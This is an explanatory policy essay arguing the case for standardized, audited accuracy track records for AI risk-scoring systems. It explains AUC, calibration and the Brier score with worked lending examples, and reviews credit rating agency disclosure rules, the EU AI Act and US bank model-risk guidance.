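# Mandatory Track-Record Disclosure for AI Systems That Issue Risk Judgments

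## How the accuracy of a risk judgment is measured

A risk judgment is a score, grade or probability that states how likely a bad event is for a given person, firm or case. Lenders, hospitals, courts and security services now get many such judgments from AI systems. The US company Upstart supplies banks with machine-learning models that estimate how likely a personal-loan applicant is to default. The systematic review *Before Sepsis Strikes* assesses models that estimate which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after major abdominal surgery. In security, courts in parts of the United States have consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that grades defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Other security software scores how closely a camera image resembles a stored photograph (face recognition) or how dangerous a traveller or message may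 be (threat screening).

A bank, surgeon or judge using a risk judgment has to act before anyone can know whether it was right. The outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted, the patient developed an infection or the defendant was rearrested, is known only months or years later. Anyone who holds both the old judgments and the outcomes can then compare them. The policy question is whether regulators should require providers (the organizations that build or sell the AI systems) and deployers (those that use them to make decisions) to make this comparison and publish the results as standardized, audited figures.

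An audit here means a check of the reported figures against the underlying records by someone outside the reporting organization. Some AI systems are already audited, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) notes that most auditors publish neither their findings nor their procedures, often because their clients insist on confidentiality. A duty to publish would therefore change current practice even for systems that are already audited.

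### Track records and validation studies

A track record is the full set of a system's past judgments in real use, matched to their outcomes. A validation study tests a system on a chosen set of cases, usually before or outside real use. Both yield accuracy figures, which can look identical.

Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) makes a language model play a panel of five physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. Microsoft's researchers published their results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and the company announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online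 references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the test ran. Each case opened with a summary of two or three sentences. The system, or a physician typing into the same interface, then asked questions and ordered tests. A second language model held the full case file and released a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case didn't mention a test that was ordered, this model made up a plausible result. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A 4 or a 5 counted as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would then stay largely the same. Physicians on the team regraded 112 of the answers and disagreed with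 the grading model on five.

The study by Nori and colleagues is careful, but it isn't a track record, because no patient's care depended on the answers. The journal that published the cases picks them because they are hard and instructive, and every patient in them was ill, so the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. That rate is one of the first things a hospital would need to know before putting the system in its waiting room. EconoTimes adds that the simulations do not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes, and that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists.

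Microsoft plans a further test with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Researchers will test how well the tool can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms by comparing its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Real patients make this a much better test, but it is still a validation study, done at one hospital over a chosen period with researchers watching. Results on real patients can easily be mistaken for evidence about real use. After another *Science* paper tested language models on physicians' reasoning tasks, the method was described in the press release as having outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study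 evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task had been a blinded second opinion, with no real-time decisions or patient management.

Validation studies also differ in the data they use. A model usually does better on the data used to develop it than on new cases, so *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, recommends internal validation, which corrects for this effect, followed by external validation on independent data. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review, likewise does not treat results from development data as equal to externally validated ones. Validation studies do have some advantages over track records. They can be done before the system is used on anyone, and they can test a machine and a physician on the same cases, which everyday use rarely allows.

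### One thousand borrowers

The same measures apply to both kinds of evidence, and one invented example is enough to define them. In a group of 1,000 borrowers, 100 default, so the base rate, the share of the whole group that has the bad outcome, is 10%. Systems A and B both put the same 800 borrowers in a low-risk grade and the other 200 in a high-risk grade. They differ only in the probability of default they state for each grade.

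| Grade | Borrowers | Defaults | Observed default rate | System A states | System B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| High risk | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Discrimination is how well a system ranks the cases that turn out badly above those that do not (the term does not refer to unfair treatment here). The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve. As *TRIAGE*, a set of reporting guidelines for medical AI, explains, the curve shows how the share of bad cases a system catches and the share of good cases it wrongly flags change together as the threshold for flagging moves. In lending, for example, the AUC is the probability that the system rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with a tie counting as half.

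In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 60 × 760 = 45,600 of them, the defaulter is in the high-risk grade and the non-defaulter is in the low-risk grade, so the ranking is right. In 40 × 140 = 5,600 the ranking is wrong. The remaining 38,800 pairs share a grade and count half, which adds 19,400. The AUC is therefore 65,000 / 90,000, or 0.72. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1.0 means a perfect ranking. For comparison, *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, a review of models for patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the liver, found that 38% of the studies had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80, and 46.5% had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70.

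A and B both have an AUC of 0.72, because the AUC depends only on the order in which a system ranks people. They differ in calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cases given 10% turn out badly. A is perfectly calibrated. Among the customers B puts at 1%, 5% default, and among those it puts at 10%, 30% do. Calibration can be summarized by the ratio of observed to expected events, which *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends for heart devices. A's probabilities imply 40 + 60 = 100 defaults and 100 occur, a ratio of 1. B's imply 8 + 20 = 28, a ratio of about 3.6. A bank that relied on B to set its interest rates and reserves would provide for 28 defaults and have 100.

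The ratio can also miss errors. A forecaster who states 10% for every borrower also expects 100 defaults and also scores 1, but is wrong about both grades. Calibration has to hold within each grade or band of risk, which a figure for the whole group cannot show.

Researchers often leave out calibration, which the article *Calibration* describes as a key but often overlooked aspect of performance. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites an older review in which 63% of models had a measure of discrimination and only 36% had one of calibration. In the liver review, 42.3% of studies gave no calibration figure. Even peer-reviewed studies often omit calibration, so if a regulator asked only for "accuracy", companies would probably supply only an AUC, which would not distinguish A from B.

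### The Brier score

The Brier score puts ranking and calibration into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of cases, p the stated probability and y the outcome. Lower is better.

For system A, each of the 40 defaulters in the low-risk grade adds (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 and each of the 760 other borrowers adds 0.05² = 0.0025, for a subtotal of 38. In the high-risk grade, the 60 defaulters add 0.49 each and the 140 others add 0.09 each, for a subtotal of 42. Dividing the total of 80 by the 1,000 borrowers gives a score of 0.080. The same calculation gives 0.089 for system B and 0.090 for stating a 10% risk for every borrower.

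| Forecast | Defaults expected | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| System B | 28 | 0.72 | 0.089 |
| 10% for everyone | 100 | 0.50 | 0.090 |

So B scores only slightly better than a forecaster who knows nothing but the base rate, although it can rank people by risk. The reason is visible when the Brier score is split into a part for discrimination and a part for calibration, a decomposition that *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) also discusses. Stating the base rate for everyone gives a score of 0.090. Sorting people into two grades with different true default rates lowers the score by 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010 for both A and B. Misstating the probabilities then raises B's score by 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.20², or about 0.009, while A has no such penalty.

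*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) argues for using the measure in this kind of comparison, where neither of two models is better on both counts. One drawback for anyone publishing the score is that it depends on the base rate. If only 1% of borrowers default, predicting 1% for everyone scores 0.0099. A system that scored 0.05 on those borrowers would do about five times worse than that, even though 0.05 looks excellent next to A's 0.080. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) describes one fix, which is to rescale the score against that of a forecast with no information about individuals. On that scale, A improves on the uninformed forecast by 11% and B by less than 1%.

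The same paper warns that a badly calibrated model with good discrimination can get a better Brier score than a better calibrated one with average discrimination. The last two rows of the table show a small example. B has a better Brier score than the flat 10%, but a bank deciding how much money to hold against losses would be far better off with the flat 10%. The ordinary Brier score also ignores differences in the harm that mistakes cause. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary blood test, and *Weighted Brier Score* proposes building such differences into the measure. A regulator should therefore ask for several numbers. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that researchers commonly report AUC and Brier score together, and a table comparing stated and observed rates for each grade would add information that neither number gives.

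### Why "percent correct" misleads

The most familiar measure of accuracy is the share of predictions that came true. If a system states probabilities, someone must first choose a threshold that turns them into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the bank treats the high-risk grade as a prediction of default. It is right about the 60 people in that grade who default and the 760 in the low-risk grade who do not, which makes 820 correct predictions out of 1,000, or 82%.

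A forecast that none of the 1,000 borrowers will default is right for 900 of them, or 90%. It identifies no risky borrowers, yet its accuracy is eight points higher than the system's. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes the same point about screening for rare conditions, where a model that gives every patient the majority answer has high accuracy but no clinical value.

The system's 82% accuracy combines its results for defaulters and non-defaulters. It catches 60 of the 100 defaulters, a sensitivity of 60%, and clears 760 of the 900 others, a specificity of 84%. Of the 200 people it flags, 60 default, a positive predictive value of 30%. That value depends on the base rate, which is why security is the hardest of the three fields for this kind of statistic. If a system with the same sensitivity and specificity screened 100,000 travellers, of whom 100 were dangerous,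 it would flag about 15,600 people, and only 60 of them, or one in 260, would be dangerous. Clearing every traveller would be 99.9% accurate but would miss all 100 dangerous ones.

MAI-DxO's 83% is also a percentage of this type. It is more informative than the bank's 82%, because an open-ended diagnosis has no majority answer for a physician to default to. But a doctor cannot tell from it how far to trust any single answer. The system keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses with probabilities. In the earlier version of the study, Nori and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and the cost of the tests but did not score the probabilities.

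### What a reporting rule has to settle

Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor needs criteria clear enough to support an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. The instruction "Publish your Brier score" is not clear enough. A company must make at least five choices before calculating the score, so two honest companies could publish scores that cannot be compared.

Measured accuracy depends partly on how the outcome is defined. Default might mean a payment 30 days late, a payment 90 days late or a bankruptcy, and the base rate falls with each step. For a court's risk score, the choice between rearrest and conviction matters even more, since neither is the same as committing a crime. In the MAI-DxO study, the outcome was agreement with a published diagnosis, with a chosen cut-off of 4 out of 5. A stricter cut-off could have lowered the scores of both the AI system and the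 physicians, but not raised them.

Measured accuracy also depends on the time horizon, because a five-year loan that looks sound after twelve months may still fail in the fourth year. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* handles this by computing the Brier score at one stated time or averaging it over an interval. Either method would work for a reporting rule, provided every company uses the same one.

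The figures also depend on which population is counted, so they can change even when the system doesn't. If another 1,000 long-standing customers join the 1,000 borrowers, all in the low-risk grade and none of whom defaults, System A's AUC rises from 0.72 to 0.76 and its Brier score drops from 0.080 to 0.041. But its calibration gets worse, because the low-risk grade now defaults at about 2% against a stated 5%. A rule that lets each lender decide whom to count would favor the lender with the safest customers. In medicine, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns that a model can keep its good ranking but still state poor probabilities once hospitals apply it in a new setting.

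The choice of which version of a system to measure matters more for AI systems than it did for older statistical scores. Nori and colleagues reported accuracies of 79.9%, 81.9% and 85.5% for three configurations of MAI-DxO built on the same OpenAI model. They also found that its panel method raised the accuracy of models from several other companies by 11 percentage points on average, so the result also depends on the underlying model. If a provider changes that model every few months, no version may last long enough for a five-year loan, or even a one-year one, to show whether its judgments were right. Pooling the versions gives enough cases, but the resulting figure doesn't describe the system currently in use.

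Finally, some cases have no known outcome. Suppose 100 of the low-risk borrowers who had not defaulted move their loans to another bank. If the lender counts them as repaid, the grade's default rate stays at 5%. If it leaves them out, the rate becomes 40 out of 700, or 5.7%, and system A looks slightly too optimistic. Statisticians have methods for adjusting the Brier score when follow-up stops early. Credit rating agencies more simply publish transition matrices, tables that show what share of ratings in each starting grade stayed the same, changed, defaulted, or ended because the debt was repaid or the rating was withdrawn. Neither approach helps with applicants the bank rejected, because they never had a loan.

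## How credit rating agencies came to publish their track records

Credit rating agencies in the United States have had to publish track records since 2007. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, or a bond is to be repaid, usually on a letter scale from AAA at the top to D for default. Most ratings are decided by committees of analysts rather than AI, but they are still risk judgments whose outcomes become known later.

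The agencies also faced most of the choices that a reporting rule for AI would have to settle, such as how to define the outcome and how to treat cases that drop out. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at first left these choices to the agencies, but over the next seven years it took over most of them.

### Enron and the first rules

In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokerage firms had to hold against the bonds they owned. It counted only ratings from agencies it designated nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). Other regulators and private investors adopted the label. *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), a Government Accountability Office report, cites a survey that found 81 references to NRSRO ratings in federal banking and securities law and guidance. Yet the SEC recognized the agencies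 by staff letter and had no formal program for supervising them.

The three largest agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, rated the energy company Enron as investment grade (BBB or better) until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Congress ordered the SEC to study the industry and in 2006 passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act. The Act set up a registration system and made registered agencies disclose their procedures, past performance and conflicts of interest, chiefly that the borrower usually pays for its own rating. It also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. AI companies that worry about regulators dictating how they build models might accept a disclosure requirement with the same limit.

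Congress gave the SEC nine months to write the rules, and the SEC adopted them in June 2007. Agencies had to publish performance statistics for short, medium and long periods, but the SEC did not specify how long each period was or how to calculate the statistics. Several agencies had already been publishing studies of their own ratings, so the rules added the most disclosure among newly registered agencies.

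That same year, more American homeowners with subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) stopped paying, and the agencies downgraded many of the bonds built from those loans. The new statistics could hardly have helped anyone foresee this, because an agency's record up to June 2007 covered years of rising house prices, when few mortgage bonds failed. SEC examiners reported in July 2008 that some of the three largest agencies appeared to have struggled with the number and complexity of the new products, and that the agencies seemed to monitor existing ratings less rigorously than they assigned new ones.

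The SEC tightened the disclosure rules twice in 2009. In February it defined the three periods as one, three and ten years and required default rates as well as transition rates, which show how ratings moved between grades. It also ordered agencies that borrowers pay to publish the rating histories of a random 10% of their outstanding ratings. Later that year it told every agency to publish the full history of each rating it had first issued on or after June 26, 2007. The SEC wanted outsiders to be able to calculate their own performance statistics.

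In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act required performance disclosures that were comparable between agencies, were clear to investors with different levels of expertise, and included withdrawn ratings. The SEC proposed rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014 as *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014). The rules took effect in stages between November 2014 and June 2015.

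### What an agency publishes

An agency registers by filing a document called Form NRSRO, which it then has to update every year. In 2026 the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* counted 11 registered agencies. Exhibit 1 of the form contains the track record, as a set of transition matrices. An agency produces each matrix in four steps:

1. It takes one class of ratings, such as those of corporate borrowers, and lists every rating in force on the start date. For the one-year matrix covering 2025, that date is December 31, 2024. It leaves out borrowers already in default.
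2. It sorts the list by grade. All the borrowers that start with the same grade form a cohort.
3. At the end of the period it records what happened to each one. The rating may have stayed the same or moved to another grade, the borrower may have defaulted or repaid the debt, or the agency may have withdrawn the rating for some other reason.
4. It divides each of these counts by the size of the cohort.

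The agency then does the same for three-year and ten-year periods, and for each of its other classes: banks and other financial institutions, insurers, governments, and several kinds of structured product (bonds that pay out from a pool of loans).

GAO's review includes a hypothetical matrix for 2009 to show how to read the result. Two of its rows appear below, converted from percentages into numbers of borrowers. They omit the columns for the top three grades, which are zero in both rows.

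| Grade on January 1 | BBB | BB | B | CCC | CC | Default | Withdrawn | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 47 | 450 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 541 |
| CC | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 40 |

Of the 541 borrowers rated B at the start of the year, 450 were still rated B at the end. Another 48 had moved up, 30 had moved down, and 4 had defaulted. The agency had withdrawn the ratings of the remaining 9, and the matrix does not show what happened to them. The default rate is between 0.7%, if none of the 9 defaulted, and 2.4%, if all of them did.

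In the CC row the withdrawn column matters far more. Eight borrowers defaulted and the agency withdrew 16 ratings, so the published default rate is 20% but the true one could be as high as 60%. Ten-year matrices often show many withdrawals even for good grades, because many debts mature and many companies merge in that time. A withdrawal is usually harmless, but an agency can also drop a rating because the borrower stopped supplying information, which may be a bad sign. Today's matrices therefore separate repaid debts from ratings withdrawn for other reasons, while GAO's matrix combines them in a single column.

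Alongside the matrices, each agency publishes a machine-readable file of rating histories. The file identifies each borrower or bond and gives the date and content of every rating action, so outsiders can trace how a rating changed. Agencies have 12 months to add a new action if the borrower paid for the rating and 24 months if not. The longer period protects agencies that sell their ratings to subscribers, who might stop paying if the same information soon became free.

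### What GAO found in 2010

When GAO reviewed the agencies' 2009 figures, the SEC had specified which statistics to publish but not how to calculate them. The nine agencies that rated corporate borrowers used at least five different methods for the default rate. GAO could not work out one agency's method.

An invented example shows how much the method can matter. Suppose 1,000 borrowers start with the same grade, and in each of the next three years 10 of them default and the agency withdraws the ratings of 200 others. The three formulas below correspond to methods that GAO found in use.

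| Method | Calculation | Three-year default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count withdrawn borrowers as if they had stayed and not defaulted | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Count each borrower only for the years it kept its rating | 1 − (990/1,000 × 780/790 × 570/580) | 3.9% |
| Leave out every borrower whose rating was withdrawn | 30 / 400 | 7.5% |

In this example, one record gives a default rate 2.5 times as high as another, though no agency lied or made an error. GAO thought the first method probably understates defaults, because an agency is less likely to learn of a default once it has withdrawn the rating. The other two methods assume that borrowers with withdrawn ratings default about as often as the rest, but these borrowers may default more or less often.

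The agencies also differed over which years to count. Some reported only the latest period, while one averaged its one-year transition rates over every year from 1981 to 2009. An average is a better guide to an ordinary year, while the latest period shows how the ratings held up in a crisis. GAO accepted both approaches as valid but noted that readers could not compare their results.

Two agencies measured defaults against the first rating a borrower received, so a company that started at AAA thirty years ago and slid slowly to CCC before failing counts as an AAA default, even though investors had years of warning. Four agencies gave only percentages, so a reader could not tell whether a 20% default rate meant one borrower out of five or 10,000 out of 50,000.

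GAO then tried and failed to calculate comparable statistics from the 10% samples that seven agencies had published. Some files did not show where a rating history began. One file did not distinguish the rating of a company from the ratings of its individual bonds. None came with an explanation of its variables. One agency reported no defaults because it did not treat default as a grade on its scale.

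The samples were also unrepresentative because agencies drew them only from ratings still outstanding, which excluded every withdrawn rating. One agency told GAO that about 20% of the defaults it reported for companies, banks and insurers happened after it had withdrawn the rating. A sample drawn this way would have omitted those defaults and made the agency's ratings look better than they were, even without any dishonesty.

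The full histories had a different gap because they started with ratings issued from June 26, 2007, and could omit any company an agency had rated before then. GAO searched one agency's file for Ford, General Electric and the insurer Allstate and found no company rating for any of them. Newly rated companies tend to be riskier, so a default rate calculated from such a file would reflect those companies more than the agency's ratings as a whole.

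The 2014 rules responded to these findings one by one, as GAO's web page for *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010) records:

| What GAO found in 2010 | What the SEC changed in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Agencies calculated and presented the rates differently | Instructions for Exhibit 1 now set a consistent method and layout |
| Some classes mixed very different products | New classes and subclasses |
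| The 10% samples were unrepresentative | The SEC abolished the samples |
| The files lacked data needed to rebuild a history, and no agency explained its variables | The SEC now specifies the data fields |
| The files could omit defaults, withdrawn ratings and long-established companies | The files must include defaults, withdrawn ratings and the types of rating that analysts normally use for each class |
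| Agencies counted their outstanding ratings in different ways | Form NRSRO now explains how to count them |

GAO marks all of these recommendations as implemented. The SEC's handling of the samples is the most useful precedent for AI. A sample costs less to publish than a full record and exposes less data, so a regulator of lenders or hospitals that use AI would probably consider one. The SEC tried samples and could have fixed their problems, but it chose to require the full record instead.

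A uniform formula does not make agencies fully comparable, as GAO warned at the time. Some agencies grade only the likelihood of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. Some try to discount short-term economic swings and so change ratings slowly, which makes their transition rates look steadier. Agencies also rate different borrowers. In 2010, Realpoint rated only bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and two Japanese agencies concentrated on Japanese debt. The SEC could do little about most of these differences, because the 2006 Act barred it from regulating rating methods.

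### Standard & Poor's objection

The largest agencies raised the most basic objection to the rules. In a letter to the SEC, Standard & Poor's (2011) argued that default rates are the wrong test of a rating, because none of the three big agencies defines a grade by a target default rate. A BBB rating means that the borrower is safer than one rated BB and riskier than one rated A, not that a certain share of BBB borrowers will repay. On this view, if defaults rise in every grade during a recession but the order of the grades holds, the ratings have worked as intended.

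Standard & Poor's asked the SEC to emphasize a measure of ranking instead, such as the Gini coefficient. For a yes-or-no outcome like default, the Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one. Lending systems A and B from the earlier example would both have a Gini coefficient of 0.44, although B badly understated the risk. The agency was asking the SEC to judge it mainly on discrimination and secondarily on calibration.

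The objection is partly right, because a grade that states no probability cannot be miscalibrated in the strict sense or given a Brier score. But investors and regulators used ratings as more than a ranking. SEC rules at the time let brokerage firms hold less capital against bonds with investment-grade ratings, which makes sense only if "investment grade" means a roughly stable level of risk. A mortgage bond and a corporate bond with the same grade could also differ greatly in risk, even if the agency had ranked the bonds within each class perfectly. Standard & Poor's itself said it checked whether each grade's default rate was out of line with similar periods in the past, though it treated this as secondary.

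In 2014 the SEC kept default and transition rates as the required figures and standardized them. Dodd-Frank had called for disclosures that let users judge the accuracy of ratings and compare agencies, and a ranking measure such as the Gini coefficient cannot by itself show how often BBB bonds default. Agencies could still publish Gini coefficients, as Standard & Poor's already did. Standard & Poor's had also opposed a Dodd-Frank requirement that the form accompanying each rating give an expected probability of default and an expected loss, but the SEC kept it.

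The objection applies only to some AI systems. The developer of a court tool that grades defendants from 1 to 10 could claim, like a rating agency, that its scores only rank people, but the developer of a lending model that states a 4% chance of default could not.

In its letter, Standard & Poor's also disputed the SEC's proposed definition of default. The SEC had proposed to count a borrower as defaulting if it missed a payment due under the terms of its debt, or if the agency considered it in default by its own definition. Standard & Poor's warned that the first test alone would miss distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower persuades its lenders to accept something worth less than they are owed. It accepted that the two tests together would cover most real defaults, but preferred to let each agency use and publish its own definition, and called those of the largest agencies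 "roughly comparable, albeit not identical." The SEC's proposal still leaves some room for differences between agencies, since the second test depends on each agency's own judgment.

Standard & Poor's had a weaker case on withdrawn ratings. It told the SEC that following borrowers after withdrawal would often be impractical, because an agency that no longer rates a borrower may never learn whether the debt was repaid. Yet three of the four agencies GAO had asked did follow these borrowers. Standard & Poor's also described a safeguard against hiding bad news. If a borrower that expects a downgrade asks to have its rating withdrawn, the agency decides whether to downgrade before it withdraws the rating.

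The SEC had also asked whether the proposed statistics would force agencies to reveal proprietary information, and Standard & Poor's said they would not. A table of grades and outcomes reveals little about how an agency or company reached the grades, so it should expose few of the trade secrets that AI companies often cite when they object to disclosure.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union passed its own regulation of rating agencies in 2009 and amended it in 2011 and 2013. The 2011 amendment made a single EU body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the direct supervisor of the agencies. Like the SEC, ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings or rating methods.

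In the United States, each agency calculates its own transition matrices following the SEC's instructions. In the EU, agencies send their rating data to a central database run by ESMA, and the public can use it to obtain default rates and transition matrices by agency, period and type of borrower. Because ESMA applies one method to all the data, the EU system avoids the problem GAO found in 2010, and nobody has to check each agency's calculations. It doesn't correct errors in the data themselves, so an agency that fails to record a default will appear to have a better record than it does.

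The 2013 amendment added the European Rating Platform, a public website that opened in 2016, where investors can compare different agencies' individual ratings of the same borrower. Ratings that an agency produces only for paying investors are exempt.

The same amendment made agencies liable to investors and to the borrowers they rate. A claimant must show that the agency broke one of the rules listed in the regulation, intentionally or through gross negligence, and that this affected a rating and caused a loss. An investor must also show that it relied on the rating with reasonable care. A rating that proves wrong is not enough by itself. A misstated default rate in a published table would usually not be enough either, because it comes after the ratings and does not affect them. The main sanction for errors in the performance data is a fine from ESMA.

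### Who checks the figures

In the United States, the first check on Exhibit 1 is the agency's own certification. The person who signs Form NRSRO for the agency certifies that its contents, including the exhibits, are accurate in all significant respects, and the agency repeats this certification every year. The SEC can penalize false statements, but the agency is still vouching for its own record.

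In 2010 the SEC's examiners were short of staff. They had planned to examine the three largest agencies every two years and the others every three, but GAO doubted that they could keep to that schedule, since two of the examinations had taken more than 18 months. The registration process was also weak. The SEC had only 90 days to decide on an application and no express power to examine an applicant first, so its staff recommended registering some agencies despite unresolved concerns about them.

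Dodd-Frank then required the SEC to examine every agency each year and publish a summary of the main findings. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the staff reports, the latest of which came out in April 2026.

Dodd-Frank lists eight subjects that each annual examination must cover, such as conflicts of interest, internal controls, governance and whether the agency follows its own procedures, but the accuracy of the performance statistics is not one of them. Examiners may still look at the statistics, and could recalculate a matrix from the agency's records. According to GAO, examiners in 2010 typically asked whether an agency had disclosed, documented and followed its procedures. They could not assess whether its ratings were accurate, because the 2006 Act forbids the SEC to evaluate the substance of a rating. Checking the arithmetic of a default table should not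 breach that ban, since it involves no opinion about any rating.

No SEC rule requires an outside auditor to check Exhibit 1. Agencies must give the SEC audited financial statements every year, but those audits cover revenue and expenses, not default rates.

The rating-history files allow a partial check of the matrix in Exhibit 1. Once the histories are released, after a delay of a year or more, a researcher can use them to rebuild the matrix and compare the two. This would reveal a miscalculated rate or a cohort with missing borrowers, but not a default that the agency never recorded, because the matrix and the files both come from the agency's records.

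## What the law already requires of AI used in credit, medicine and security

No law in the European Union or the United States requires providers or deployers of AI systems to publish standardized track records like those of the credit rating agencies. Several laws require part of such a record. Some require an organization to measure accuracy but let it keep the figures private. Others require that users be given figures, but only from tests done before sale. Lawmakers and agencies weakened or postponed several of these rules in 2026.

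### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the widest reach. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess whether an individual is creditworthy, set prices for life and health insurance, triage emergency patients, estimate whether someone will reoffend, or judge the security risk a traveller poses. The list doesn't cover loans to companies or fraud detection. AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk under a separate rule, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess most such products.

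Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act specifies no metric or minimum level. It leaves these details to harmonized standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

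The two bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until there is a standard on accuracy, a provider can declare an AUC alone, which would not distinguish lending system A from system B in the earlier example.

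Article 13 also requires the instructions to give deployers the accuracy figures from the provider's testing, the accuracy they can expect in use, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, the instructions must include figures for particular groups of people. All of this describes the system before sale, so the instructions contain validation results and not a track record.

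Under Annex VIII of the EU AI Act as adopted, providers of most Annex III systems must upload their instructions for use, which include the system's declared accuracy, to an EU database that anyone can search. A rejected loan applicant could then look up the declared accuracy of the scoring system. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control don't have to upload their instructions, and they register in a section closed to the public.

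Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires each provider to set up a system that collects and analyzes data on how its product performs after sale, following a written plan. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a track record, but providers can keep the results private unless a supervisory authority demands them. Providers may also lack the data they need. For example, a bank knows which borrowers defaulted, but the company that sold it the model may not. Deployers must monitor the systems they use and inform providers "where relevant", but they have no general duty under the Act to share outcomes, and police forces can withhold sensitive operational data.

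Providers of credit-scoring systems and most police systems assess their own compliance before sale. Medical devices that need an outside assessment under device law also get one for the AI rules, as do some biometric systems. Supervisory authorities can demand a provider's documentation and investigate, but nobody has to routinely recompute the declared accuracy.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. A system already on the market when its date arrives will generally come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the omnibus mostly postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk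 systems and left them in place. Companies therefore have no duty to declare an accuracy figure for a credit model until December 2027.

### Credit

US bank supervisors have expected lenders to compare predictions with outcomes since at least 2011. That year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance described three parts of validation: checking that the model's design makes sense, monitoring how it runs, and "outcomes analysis". For a lending model, outcomes analysis means comparing forecast defaults with actual defaults, using loans from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

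Under the guidance, people who neither built nor used a model were supposed to check it. A bank that bought its model still had to compare the vendor's scores with its own borrowers' repayments, even if the vendor kept the code secret. A bank that followed the guidance closely would have something close to a track record for each model. Outsiders would never see it, because the results go to the bank's management and its examiners, and examiners' findings are confidential. The guidance also let each bank choose its own measures, so two banks' results might not be comparable even if both published them.

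Supervisors have since relaxed these expectations. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced the 2011 text with shorter guidance that mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps validation and monitoring but leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it has no direct instructions for checking a language model's judgments on loan applications. Both versions are guidance, which examiners can't enforce like a regulation, and neither applies to lenders that aren't banks.

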